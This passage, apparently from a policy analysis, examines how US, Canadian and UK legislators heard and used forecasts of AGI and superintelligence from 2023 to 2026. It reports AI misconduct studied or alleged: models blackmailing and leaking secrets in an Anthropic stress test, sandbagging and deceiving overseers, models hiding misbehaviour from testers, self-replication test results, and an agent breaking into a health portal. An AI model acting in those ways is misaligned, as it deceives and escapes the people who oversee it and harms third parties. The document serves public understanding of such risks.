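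Serving executives had been less forthcoming in the same room. In 2023, Altman had given no date for AGI, and Amodei had given one only for the danger from biological weapons. Toner quoted public remarks in which Amodei put the chance of a catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%, and Altman described the bad case as "lights out for all of us".

Richard Blumenthal, the chair, told the hearing that "one to three years has been the latest prediction". He left out Toner's qualifier "some", so anyone who heard only him would have thought that the shortest forecast in her testimony was the standard one. In 2023 he had similarly left out the later date in Amodei's forecast about biological weapons.

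### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission went much further two months later. Congress created the commission in 2000 to report on how trade and economic ties with China affect national security, and unlike CRS, it can recommend what Congress should do. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 members approved, contains 32 recommendations. The first is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

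The commission wanted Congress to authorise and fund multiyear government contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that decides which government orders suppliers must fill first.

The commission gave two definitions of AGI in one sentence. It wrote that AGI would at least equal people in every kind of mental work, and also that it would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system could match an ordinary person at everything and still be worse than the best mathematicians, lawyers and chess players. The first definition matches how most people use the term, and the second is close to superintelligence. The managers of a crash programme could declare success years earlier under the first definition than under the second. Congress would also need to know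 which of the two it was racing China to build.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission offered no evidence that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was near. It gave no date, named no forecaster and described no trend leading to it. The term appears in the commission's recommendation but not in the discussion of AI in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter meant to support the recommendation.

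That chapter compares American and Chinese chips, computing power, models and data, and finds the United States ahead in most of them. One think tank put Chinese firms about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Industry insiders told the *New York Times* that Chinese companies trailed by at least a year in generative AI, and the chairman of Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, said they trailed by at least two years. By June 2024 some analysts thought two Chinese models had matched GPT-4 on certain measures. This is good evidence that China was trying to catch up in AI, but it does not show that China was trying to build AGI or that anyone could do so soon.

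The commission was more careful with claims by Chinese companies. A Huawei executive had said that one of its chips reached up to 80% of the performance of an American rival, Nvidia's A100, in training language models. The commission also cited an independent analysis by Toner's research centre at Georgetown University, which found that the improvement over Huawei's previous chip was smaller than advertised. It also noted that the Chinese company Baidu had passed off a recording as a live demonstration of its chatbot. If the commissioners had treated AGI the same way, they would have asked who expected it, on what grounds, and what independent researchers thought.

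Critics also found technical mistakes. The chapter refers to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and states that generative models "transmit algorithms into text". Neither error affects the comparison with China, but a specialist reviewer would probably have corrected both.

Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who gave an opening statement at the commission's February 2024 hearing on emerging technologies, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. He was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the US military and could have benefited from a large government AI programme. That connection is a reason to ask for his evidence, which the commission's own chapter did not include.

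Two other commissioners defended the idea in an interview with Axios in February 2025. Michael Kuiken, who had proposed it, said AGI seemed to be where everyone was heading. He thought Americans should expect China's progress to surprise them at any time, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that China was further ahead than they had thought. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model that surprised many people in Washington, which made his warning easier to believe.

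Like Lord Rees's comparison with fire insurance, Kuiken's argument justifies preparing for an event whose probability nobody knows. But an American crash programme could persuade China to start its own, whereas buying insurance does not make a fire more likely. When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks and said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government, but he did not address whether any government could control it.

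Later testimony cast doubt on the idea of a race to AGI. In April 2026, Kyle Chan told the House select committee on China that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI. He pointed to national plans for using AI in manufacturing, health care, research, education and government. Published plans may not reveal everything a government is doing, and Chan added that China's military and security agencies had long wanted AI too. Still, he gave Congress evidence about China's aims, which the commission had not done. He estimated that the best Chinese models were several months or more behind the American ones, so the competition in AI was close even if China was not aiming for AGI.

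### A forecast without a date

Jim Mitre, who directs RAND's work on global and emerging risks, discussed AGI with a Senate Armed Services subcommittee on 25 March 2025 without forecasting it. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked the subcommittee to imagine a leading AI company announcing that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers. He then asked what the government would do.

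Mitre thought that AGI would raise five problems:

- One country might suddenly gain a "wonder weapon", such as the ability to break through an enemy's computer defences in a single strike.
- The balance of power might shift more gradually as armed forces adopted AGI, for instance by making it easier to find hidden forces.
- AGI might guide people without expertise through the steps of making dangerous weapons.
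- It might act independently of the people who built it.
- The race to build it might make countries so nervous that it provoked a war.

The last problem is an objection to the commission's plan, although both Mitre and the commissioners took AGI seriously. A member of Congress who accepted that AGI was coming would still have had to decide whether racing towards it would make the country safer.

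Mitre's scenario is more useful than most definitions of AGI because officials would know when it had happened. They could give the model programming tasks and compare its work with that of the best programmers. A plan for responding would also be worth having whether the announcement came in 2027 or 2035. Mitre said the announcement might come "in the next few years", but he gave no source, and little in his argument depends on that timing.

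Congress cannot use a scenario to decide how much to spend. Mitre mostly avoided this problem by recommending fairly cheap measures. He wanted national security staff to understand the current technology, try it on their own problems, and write plans for emergencies such as a loss of control or an unexpected Chinese lead.

An invented example shows why the price matters. Suppose that AGI would do $1 trillion of damage to an unprepared country. A $10 million contingency plan that prevented 1% of the damage would save $10 billion if AGI arrived, so it would be worth funding if the chance of AGI were above 0.1%. A $100 billion programme that prevented half the damage would save $500 billion, so it would be worth funding only if the chance were above 20%. Someone who thought AGI unlikely could therefore support Mitre's proposals and reject the commission's. The commission needed a forecast to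 defend its larger programme, but did not provide one.

Mitre's scenario has become less far-fetched since then. Public models can complete longer tasks in METR's tests than they could in March 2025, which brings them closer to the top 1% of programmers but does not make them equal.

Congress soon told the Pentagon to do some of this planning. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported in December that the annual defence bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior officials. The bill became law, and according to the Institute for Law & AI, the committee must develop policy on evaluating and governing advanced AI and AGI and on reducing their risks. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* also mentions a "proactive policy framework" for systems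 including AGI.

Creating a committee was a much smaller step than launching a Manhattan Project. Members had to agree that AGI was plausible enough to justify a committee, but they could vote for the same planning whether they expected AGI in three years or thirty.

### What CRS published

In October 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Why All the Buzz About AGI?* described artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a former fringe idea that had become a "rallying cry" for leading AI companies and a subject of policy debate. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), however, appears never to have published a paper devoted to AGI. Its list of selected AI publications, updated on 20 November 2026, has about 75 entries, none with "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence" in the title. Web searches for CRS papers on "artificial general intelligence" and "frontier AI" also turn up no general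 paper on either, although two papers from 2026 cover particular disputes about frontier models.

The list leaves out papers that mention AI only briefly, and a paper may discuss subjects that its title does not mention. CRS may also have written confidential memos on AGI for individual members. But the public list shows where its analysts put their effort. Ten entries concern infrastructure, including separate papers on data centres' use of electricity and water. Others cover robocalls, elections and the financing of AI investment. Companies were building many of the data centres in the hope of making far more capable AI. Members could learn a great deal from CRS about the electricity, water and money this required, but very little about whether it would succeed.

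The main overview from this period is the Congressional Research Service (CRS) report *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, published on 4 June 2025 by Laurie Harris, who also wrote the 2023 overview. Its main text does not mention AGI. On timing, Harris wrote only that "in a time of rapid AI development" laws might need frequent changes or periodic reviews. This is sensible advice, but "rapid" could describe a field two years away from AGI or one making modest improvements to chatbots. CRS's short paper on generative AI is no more specific. It mentions a race among companies to develop "ever-more powerful AI models" but does not say how powerful anyone expected them to become.

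Harris included one warning about waiting too long, a quotation from a 2024 Stanford University report. The report argued that governments could not wait until they had complete information, because by then it might be too late to avoid "existential or unacceptable risk". The quotation gives members of Congress a reason to act early but does not indicate how early.

The evidence again consisted mostly of measurements rather than forecasts. Harris cited Stanford's AI Index, which found that China was closing the gap with American models. She also used Epoch AI's figures on the computing power used to train individual models. In October 2023, President Biden had ordered developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a level that no existing model had reached. By May 2025, President Trump had revoked the order and, according to Epoch AI, one model, xAI's Grok-3, had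 passed that level.

This comparison is a good example of what a neutral research service can say about progress. It has a fixed threshold, two dates and a source that anyone can check, and it requires no opinion about AGI. But such a measure can stop tracking progress. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 stayed below the threshold, so a member of Congress who relied on it alone would have underestimated how quickly models were improving.

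The only executive testimony Harris quoted was Altman's request to the Senate, two years earlier, for a licensing agency. Harris then reported analysts' concern that licences would make it harder for start-ups and open-source developers to compete. Harris was right to treat a company's policy advice with suspicion, but left out that Altman wanted the licences as AI approached AGI. Without that detail, the proposal looks like a request to regulate existing products, which may make the suspicion of self-interest seem more plausible.

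The Congressional Research Service (CRS) addressed the most advanced models more directly in 2026, after the government began trying to control them. Its report *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 9 July, explains an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. The order required agencies to develop classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it.

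The analysts warned that a major developer might decline to take part, that the definition might be too narrow, and that 30 days might be too short to find the dangers. Congress could question officials on each of these points. The paper does not include a forecast of what the next models would do, though the adequacy of a voluntary system depends partly on how dangerous those models become.

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), updated on 14 October, covers the dispute over Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic justified the refusal by saying that current models were not reliable enough, a claim CRS attributed to the company. CRS then cited tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had found that safeguards were improving but that every system it tested had vulnerabilities. Harris had no comparable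 official tests to cite in 2023.

The institute's finding is only partial support, because a model that people can trick into giving harmful answers does not necessarily misidentify targets. Anthropic's admission also deserves some weight, since companies rarely tell a large customer that their product is not good enough. But the company was also defending its position in a contract dispute.

CRS was less thorough about the claim most relevant to the pace of progress. It reported, "per Anthropic", that the company had restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The institute's report, from the previous December, was too early to confirm this. CRS did not mention Epoch AI's June review, which supported the claim about exploiting flaws but found the gain in finding them unclear.

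### Bills that rely on measurement

Most of the AI bills before Congress in 2026 also avoided forecasts of AGI. In February, Senator Todd Young and three colleagues from both parties introduced a bill to establish standards, metrics and evaluation tools for AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). *The Great American AI Act*, a June discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, begins with the governance of frontier AI and also provides for AI testbeds. CRS described the draft as a framework for transparency, assessment and security testing.

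The U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (August 2026) would require yearly figures on chip designers' output and on the speed, memory and energy efficiency of the best servers built with their chips. It would also require a projection of each designer's output for the following year. Congress could check this modest forecast against the next year's report, sooner than it could check any forecast of AGI it has been given.

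Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three stronger proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which is close to what Altman had requested in 2023. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

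These powers depend on what testers find in a particular model, so Congress could grant them without deciding when AGI will arrive. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. That description seems to fit the OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian health portal in June 2026.

Its most ambitious provision would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Enforcing one would require an agreed way to measure that growth, and Toner had told the Senate in 2024 that none existed. Computing power would no longer be an adequate measure, as the Claude models of 2026 showed. METR's task lengths are a better candidate, but they mostly cover software, so a model could become much better at biology without the figure changing.

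The SAFE AI Act contains no forecast of AI progress, but most of its measures would take 18 months to begin. That delay is reasonable only if AI will not become much more dangerous in the meantime. If the length of tasks that AI models can complete kept growing as it did between March 2025 and November 2026, models would be completing tasks about 19 times as long by the time the measures took effect.

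## Inquiries and research notes in other parliaments, 2024 to 2026

Between December 2025 and February 2026, five witnesses told a committee of Canada's House of Commons when AI might match or surpass people. All five thought it could happen by about 2031. None of them worked for a company building the most advanced models, and a campaigner told members what the heads of those companies expected.

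Canada's House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, which also deals with government records and lobbying, agreed to study AI, "the challenges it poses, and how it should be regulated" (*Evidence*, 2025). The Lords committee had asked British witnesses about the next three years. The Canadian motion was broad and set no period, so witnesses could choose what to forecast and how far ahead to look.

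### Five forecasts

The years in the third column follow from the date of each hearing.

| Witness | What they forecast | When | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connor Leahy, chief executive of Conjecture, an AI safety research firm | Superintelligence | By 2030 or sooner | Unnamed "leading scientists" |
| Gabriel Alfour, Conjecture's chief technology officer | Systems that experts had warned about | 3 to 10 years (2028 to 2035) | Unnamed experts |
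| Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, head of AI Governance and Safety Canada, a non-profit | Smarter-than-human AI | 2 to 5 years (2028 to 2031) | The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal | Superintelligence | About 5 years (2031) | His own judgment; "many agree" |
| Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit | AI that can do any cognitive task a person can | 1 to 5 years (2027 to 2031) | Recent progress continuing |

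The five estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Leahy, Alfour and Tessari L'Allié were passing on what others had said, and may have relied on some of the same people. The witnesses also did not all mean the same thing. Aguirre was describing AGI, which he thought might then improve itself into superintelligence. In the ethics committee's transcript of 1 December 2025, Leahy defined superintelligence as AI that outperforms everyone at every relevant task and is "capable of acting beyond human oversight and control". This definition includes part of the danger he was warning about, since a system that people could reliably control would not count, however clever it was.

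Short timelines also suited the witnesses' campaigns. Leahy advised ControlAI, which wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. Alfour had helped found the group, and Andrea Miotti, who testified in January, runs it. Aguirre's institute had organised a public statement calling for a similar prohibition. The executives these witnesses opposed had their own reasons to forecast AGI soon, so the agreement between the two groups is less convincing.

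Krueger's forecast had the best record behind it, although the committee had only his recollection of what he thought in 2012. According to the committee's *Evidence* (2026) for 2 February, he had realised that year that deep learning might produce superintelligence "within a few decades". His new date of about 2031 is 19 years after 2012, so his estimate had changed little, whereas Bengio had cut his sharply in 2023. Krueger did not explain how he had arrived at five years.

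Aguirre gave a reason that members could have examined. He said that ten years earlier people had thought AI able to prove new theorems or write complex code was decades or centuries away, and that if similar progress continued for a couple of years, AI could match people at any cognitive task. The transcript dates this progress from 2003, which may be a slip for 2023. A 23-year trend would be better evidence than a three-year one, but he gave no measurements for either period. The early end of his range, February 2027, looked unlikely by December 2026 because models had done poorly in Epoch AI's test of research ability.

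Alfour suggested that Parliament could measure how few people a company needs to develop its next AI system. He thought this would show when AI might begin improving itself faster than anyone could follow. It is one of the warning indicators that the Lords committee had found missing in Britain, and Anthropic's estimate of Claude's share of its research is a rough version of it. But Alfour did not want governments to wait for such measurements. He said that AI systems could already manipulate people and hack, so testers were only finding out how much better they were getting at both.

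### How members used the forecasts

The committee's *Evidence* (2026) for 26 January records Michael Barrett, a Conservative, asking Tessari L'Allié which "evidence-based risks" justified urgent action by the federal government. Tessari L'Allié listed chatbots that had encouraged teenagers to kill themselves, job losses among the young, scams and cyberattacks. He said these did not by themselves justify a response by the whole government, but mattered because of where AI was heading. His argument about that direction relied heavily on the companies. He cited what they said they were building, and the timelines given by their chief executives, other experts and engineers who had resigned. Barrett replied that the government might first have to deal with the present harms.

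Tessari L'Allié called himself a generalist, said "We don't know" about the date, and hoped for 20 years. He also said that a laboratory could unveil something close to superintelligence the next day, though it probably wouldn't. Gabriel Hardy, another Conservative, summed up the timelines by saying that Canada might have a year and a half to prepare, or 20 years.

Tessari L'Allié argued that Canada should prepare for the shortest timeline because a law might take five years and a treaty longer. He compared AI to a bear cub that would be a full-grown grizzly by the time Parliament had passed rules against scratches. Treaty talks, like Mitre's contingency plans, take few enough resources that this argument alone justifies them. The argument gives weaker support to his other main proposal, that the government should treat AI as it had treated COVID-19 in 2020 and reassess its other priorities.

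Krueger went further and said one simple way to stop superintelligence would be to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. He accepted that this would be costly but thought the risk justified it. Miotti wanted an international ban, which inspectors could enforce by watching data centres large enough to see from satellites. That would work as long as dangerous models need huge amounts of computing power. The Claude models of 2026 gave some reason to doubt that they do.

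Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years until the end of 2024, gave no date. Like Saunders in the US Senate, he was most useful on what he had seen himself. A Conservative member, Michael Cooper, quoted OpenAI's statement in a lawsuit that its moderation tool could detect messages about self-harm with up to 99.8% accuracy. Adler, who had helped create the tool, said companies liked to describe what their safeguards could do, which was different from how they used them. He said OpenAI had called it a priority to stop ChatGPT from simply agreeing with its users but had not tested for this before release. He had run such tests himself for less than a dollar.

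Members sometimes put questions to witnesses who were not the best people to answer them. Hardy asked Etienne Brisson whether experts agreed about superintelligence. Brisson ran the Human Line Project, which supports people harmed by chatbots and had collected 300 cases of psychosis, 82 of them involving hospital stays. He replied that experts all agreed on the risks and that perhaps only the companies thought superintelligence was a good idea. But experts did not all agree, because LeCun had dismissed such fears in remarks that a British minister had quoted to the Lords.

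A bigger mistake went uncorrected because of the hearing's format. Each member questioned the witnesses for five or six minutes, and the chair kept strictly to time. Near the end of his turn, Abdelhaq Sari, a Liberal who said he had worked in the field, told the witnesses that "another form of AI already exists: artificial superintelligence", according to the official translation from French. Brisson answered as if this were true, and then the time ran out. Adler and Miotti, who had both described superintelligence as something companies were still trying to build, had no chance to reply. Someone who read only that exchange would conclude that superintelligence, which the other witnesses expected by about 2031, already existed.

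### The minister's answer

Evan Solomon, Canada's first minister for AI, appeared before the committee on 5 February, after it had asked for him 11 times. Members had ten turns to question him, and only one, taken by Luc Thériault of the Bloc Québécois, concerned superintelligence. In the others, members asked about matters such as data centres, deepfakes and a $240 million grant to Cohere, a Canadian AI company.

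Thériault told Solomon that "a consensus emerged before this committee" on the difference between specialised AI, which was promising in fields such as medicine, and general AI, which its own creators neither understood nor controlled. Solomon disagreed, saying there was "not necessarily a lot of consensus", according to the committee's *Evidence* (2026) for that day. He said that of the three researchers most associated with Canada's national AI institutes, Hinton and Bengio were worried, but Rich Sutton of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute had "a slightly different view". He did not say whether Sutton differed on the timing of general AI, its danger or both.

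Thériault then narrowed his claim, accepting that experts might disagree about how much time was left but insisting that they agreed there was a risk. He said the dispute was over whether people were playing Russian roulette with "one, two, or three bullets in the chamber". In a six-shot revolver, those are chances of about 17%, 33% and 50%. Aguirre had told the committee three days earlier that many of the people building AI put the odds at 10% to 20%, and the one-bullet chance is within that range. Solomon's reply about Sutton was partly fair, because several of the witnesses Thériault relied on had come to ask for a ban. Hardy had noticed in December that other witnesses were very positive about AI.

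Finally, Thériault asked whether Canada would support a pause in developing general AI. Solomon did not answer the question, but said that the government had invested $50 million in an AI safety institute, which worked with Bengio. He had said earlier that his job was to be neither a cheerleader nor a doomsayer. Mark Schaan, a senior official who stayed after the minister left, said the institute was developing tests to help companies find weaknesses in their systems. Krueger had told the committee that such tests could show that a system was dangerous but not that it was safe. Adler had added that some models were learning to hide their misbehaviour from testers, as Volkswagen's cars had done in emissions tests.

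Thériault also raised Anthropic's autumn 2025 announcement that attackers had used AI, with little human involvement, against about 30 targets. He said Canada's cybersecurity plans all predated the attack and asked what the government was doing about similar attacks. Solomon cited a cybersecurity bill and Canada's investment in quantum technology. Quantum computers may one day break the encryption that protects data, but that is a different threat from AI agents that break into networks on their own.

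The hearing produced two pieces of evidence about what AI could already do. Barrett said that the tax agency's chatbot had cost $18 million and given wrong answers 66% of the time. Solomon said that AI had helped his department get through more than 11,000 responses to a public consultation in eight days instead of eight months. The chatbot figure is more informative because somebody had checked the answers. Solomon's figure shows only that the AI was fast. Thériault read him a professor's complaint that using AI to report on AI risked building in its biases. Neither figure reveals much about the best models of 2026, but officials can check both kinds of work.

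### A subject shared among committees

The ethics committee does not appear to have published a final report by early December 2026, so its members have not had to agree in public on whether to believe the five forecasts. The Wire Report's *AI, access to information studies delayed by other priorities at ETHI committee* (2026) reported in April that the committee's chair blamed competing priorities and "parliamentary gamesmanship" for keeping it from the subject.

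The Senate of Canada's human rights committee held hearings between February and May 2026. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, says that AI was already reshaping workplaces and might reduce entry-level jobs for young people, but that its net effect on employment was "inconclusive". Aguirre had warned the House committee of "a wholesale drop-in replacement of tens of per cent of the labour force". Both could be right, because the senators were describing evidence from 2026, while Aguirre was predicting the effect of systems that did not yet exist.

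CKOM, a radio station, reported that another House committee had called for clear, standard labels on AI-generated content. Parliament could require such labels regardless of its views on AGI. Tessari L'Allié had supported labels but pointed out that anyone could photograph a labelled text and copy it without the label. The House industry committee finished its hearings on 16 June and was due to report in the autumn. Its topics included defence, autonomous weapons and public trust, according to Giuliani (2026), a volunteer with the disarmament group Mines Action Canada.

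Canada's Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology had until 31 December 2026 to report on data, ethics, safety and AI's effects on society. Leahy also testified to a Canadian Senate committee studying AI in the information and communication technology sector, this time as ControlAI's US director. With so many inquiries under way, a witness could give the same forecast to several of them, and no committee was responsible for comparing forecasts across inquiries.

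*MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament's agenda* (Legree, 2026) reported on 1 December 2026 that several Canadian parties were interested in a permanent committee on AI. Committees with wider responsibilities, such as the judiciary, science or communications, had conducted all the American and British inquiries of 2023 and 2024. Ireland already had a parliamentary committee devoted to AI. *EDMO Ireland contributes to Oireachtas Committee on artificial intelligence* (Soares Gannon, 2026) described its focus as accountability, regulation and the effects on society, and a February session dealt with truth, democracy and the integrity of information. Canada's committees had divided much the same subjects among themselves. A permanent committee could call Krueger and Aguirre back in 2027 to ask how their forecasts had turned out, but only if its members considered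 the timing of AI progress part of their job.

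## Library briefings and the Westminster debates on superintelligence, 2025 to 2026

Peers in the House of Lords raised superintelligence on at least five days between 8 January and 3 February 2026. Parliament's researchers had described the subject for them but had not said when anyone expected superintelligence to arrive. The predicted dates that peers heard came from ministers and from one another, and several speakers had received help from a group that campaigns for a ban.

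### The Lords Library on loss of control

In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned of future AI systems "which may evade human oversight and control". Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, secured a short debate on the warning for 8 January 2026, and the House of Lords Library wrote a briefing for it.

The Library described two ways in which people could lose control of AI. In passive loss of control, they stop supervising it properly. Its decisions may be too fast or complex to follow, people may trust it too much, or competition may push organisations to automate more than they can oversee. In active loss of control, the AI system undermines its supervisors. Someone might design it to do so, or developers might set an objective that leads it to pursue goals they never intended. Such a system might lie, or deliberately do badly on tests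 to hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. The distinction matters for lawmaking because a rule requiring a person to review certain decisions addresses the passive kind but would do little about a system that deceives the reviewer.

The part of the briefing that explains the danger and its likelihood has 18 footnotes, and ten of them cite the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, a scientific review that Yoshua Bengio led. Most of the others cite official bodies, including MI5, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Government Office for Science. The main evidence from a company is a study by Anthropic researchers in which AI models, given harmless business goals in a made-up company, resorted to blackmail and leaking secrets. The Library said that this was a stress test in a hypothetical setting, but did not mention that an AI developer had run it.

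The Library wrote that experts agree AI systems are "currently not capable of undermining human control" but disagree about when, "if ever", active loss of control will become a significant risk. It gave no dates. It cited one article from each side of the debate over whether superintelligence could threaten human existence. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wrote one, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google researcher, wrote the other. These two articles do not show how many experts hold either view.

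The Library also quoted AISI's finding that some of the capabilities an AI model would need to escape control "are improving". AISI had measured some of this improvement. Models' success rate in its self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, according to *Don't say I didn't warn you*, a Substack essay by thomaster. Passing such a test is much easier than escaping from a guarded data centre, so 60% is not the chance of a real escape. But by citing the two figures, the Library could have shown peers how fast the models were improving without making a prediction.

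### Competing definitions

Viscount Camrose, speaking for the Conservatives on 8 January, was the only peer in the debate to mention the Library's briefing. He said people use "AGI" to mean "a huge variety of different things", and argued that regulation would lag behind the technology until they agreed on a definition. He praised the Library for including one, but the briefing defines superintelligent AI, not AGI.

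Parliament's other research papers do not settle how to define superintelligence. POST calls both AGI and superintelligence "theoretical" in its online glossary and warns that its definitions "are not universally agreed". Elizabeth Rough of the Commons Library described superintelligence in an October briefing, *AI safety* (2026). Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, preferred a scale from a Google DeepMind paper and explained that scale to the House on 29 January.

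| Source | AGI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| POST glossary | Matches or beats people at most cognitive tasks | Beats people in most domains |
| Lords Library, January 2026 | No definition | Could outcompete people at all cognitive tasks |
| Commons Library summary, October 2026 | No definition | Has a greater intellectual capacity than people |
| DeepMind's scale, as Tarassenko described it | Has levels, starting with an unskilled person's ability | Level 5: outperforms everyone |

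A model that outperformed every scientist and programmer but often misread simple diagrams might count as superintelligent by POST's wording but not by the Lords Library's. POST's two definitions also overlap, because AI that outperforms people at most tasks fits both.

POST's January 2024 glossary still lists Bard among the most advanced AI, though Google renamed it Gemini the following month. POST does not appear to have published a paper on advanced AI in 2025 or 2026. The glossary's description of AGI as "theoretical" may still have been right in late 2026, but a reader who noticed the outdated reference to Bard could not assume that POST had checked it.

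Rough's other briefing of the year, *AI regulation in the UK* (2026), notes that AI itself has "no single, universally agreed definition". It separates narrow AI, which does one task, from generative AI, which creates content, and agentic AI, which acts on its own decisions. By June, according to thomaster, the Library stated that AGI did not yet exist. Whether that is true depends on the definition of AGI. The claim is easy to defend under OpenAI's definition, which is systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. DeepMind uses a scale of levels, so it is more useful to ask which level AI has reached. Tarassenko put general-purpose AI at level 1 in January.

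Tarassenko also expected the next generation of leading models to reach level 2. This forecast is unusually useful for a parliamentary debate because it has a scale and a rough deadline, so anyone could check it by applying DeepMind's criteria to the models of late 2026.

### Speeches written with campaigners' help

Lord Fairfax opened the debate of 8 January by thanking ControlAI for help with his speech, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes the official record. He called it "a company working in this area". He asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban. He did not say that ControlAI was campaigning for such a ban, but peers could have learned this from the Library's briefing, which described the group as a nonprofit with the support of over 100 parliamentarians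 and set out its aims.

Baroness Ritchie, a Labour peer, said ControlAI's policy advisers had briefed her that no technical solution to controlling superintelligence was in sight. Three weeks later, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath and Baroness Foster thanked ControlAI in a second debate. In December, Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, had opened a Commons debate on AI safety by thanking another campaign group, PauseAI, and urging colleagues to read its briefing (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

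This is not improper, since companies, unions and charities constantly brief legislators, and these speakers acknowledged the help in public. On 8 January Baroness Browning likewise quoted a briefing from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a professional body. But a campaign group does not have to include evidence against its case or get an outside reviewer to approve its briefing.

Some of the evidence became more alarming on its way into the chamber:

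- McCallum had said he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios" and called himself a tech optimist. The Library quoted both remarks, but Fairfax quoted only the warning and went straight on to human extinction.
- Fairfax said that Anthropic's chief executive put the chance of AI "destroying humanity" at 10% to 25%. The remark by Amodei that Helen Toner had quoted to the US Senate concerned a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation, which many people might survive.
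- The Bishop of Hereford told the House on 29 January that "early experimental examples of super AI" had threatened their programmers with blackmail. The models in such experiments were ordinary ones of their time.

Nothing in the record shows that ControlAI was responsible for these changes. Speakers with four minutes each had little room for qualifications.

MPs do use Parliament's own figures when they have them. In the December debate, a speaker cited Commons Library figures that data centres use 2.5% of Britain's electricity and are expected to use four times as much by 2030, according to Westminster Brief, another site that republishes debates. The Library had published a forecast of electricity use for a specific year, but it had no equivalent forecast for AGI that MPs could cite.

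### The debate on a moratorium

On 29 January Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, asked whether the government would propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. He pointed out that countries had agreed to reduce nuclear weapons during the Cold War and had since banned chemical weapons. He added that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had just said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined.

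Hunt's most useful example came from Baroness Harding. In the 1980s a committee under Mary Warnock recommended that scientists should not experiment on human embryos older than 14 days, at a time when they could keep embryos alive for only two days. The rule lasted for 40 years. The committee was deciding what would be acceptable if embryos could survive for longer, so it did not need to forecast when they would. Parliament could likewise decide what it would demand of a superintelligent system without agreeing on when one would arrive. The comparison is weaker on enforcement, because Warnock was proposing rules for British laboratories, while Hunt wanted every major power to accept his.

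Several peers accepted the danger of superintelligence but doubted that a moratorium was feasible. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought one desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president. Tarassenko had talked to colleagues at AISI and the Alan Turing Institute and concluded that a moratorium would be unenforceable. Lord Markham, for the Conservatives, said that North Korea had acquired nuclear weapons even though they require large, visible plants, and that superintelligence would be much easier to hide. He feared that al-Qaeda might build it first, which is hard to believe while the leading developers still need enormous data centres.

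Speakers also disagreed about timing. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, said many experts thought superintelligence could arrive within five to ten years. Lord Patel thought "the timelines are long". Tarassenko, who gave the fullest account of expert opinion, said that Yann LeCun thought superintelligence was a long way off, Geoffrey Hinton thought it much closer, and Hassabis and Amodei were in between. That order is doubtful if it refers to dates, because Hinton's 2023 estimate was five to twenty years, while a Canadian campaigner had reported that the heads of the leading companies expected smarter-than-human AI in two to five years.

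LeCun had put his own case to legislators three days earlier, at a meeting of the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, an informal group of members from both Houses. *Yan LeCun in conversation with the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by CMS, a law firm on the group's advisory board, lists possible successors to language models among the topics. Sceptics too could therefore reach Parliament without going through a research service, and so could businesses with an interest in regulation.

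Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister, gave no date and said nobody could be sure how AI would develop over "the next five, 10 or 20 years", according to Parallel Parliament. She did not say whether the government would support a moratorium.

### The exchange of 3 February

Baroness Berger, a Labour peer, then asked the government what assessment it had made of when superintelligence would arrive. Fortune (2026) reported in July that she was leading a campaign on the subject through ControlAI.

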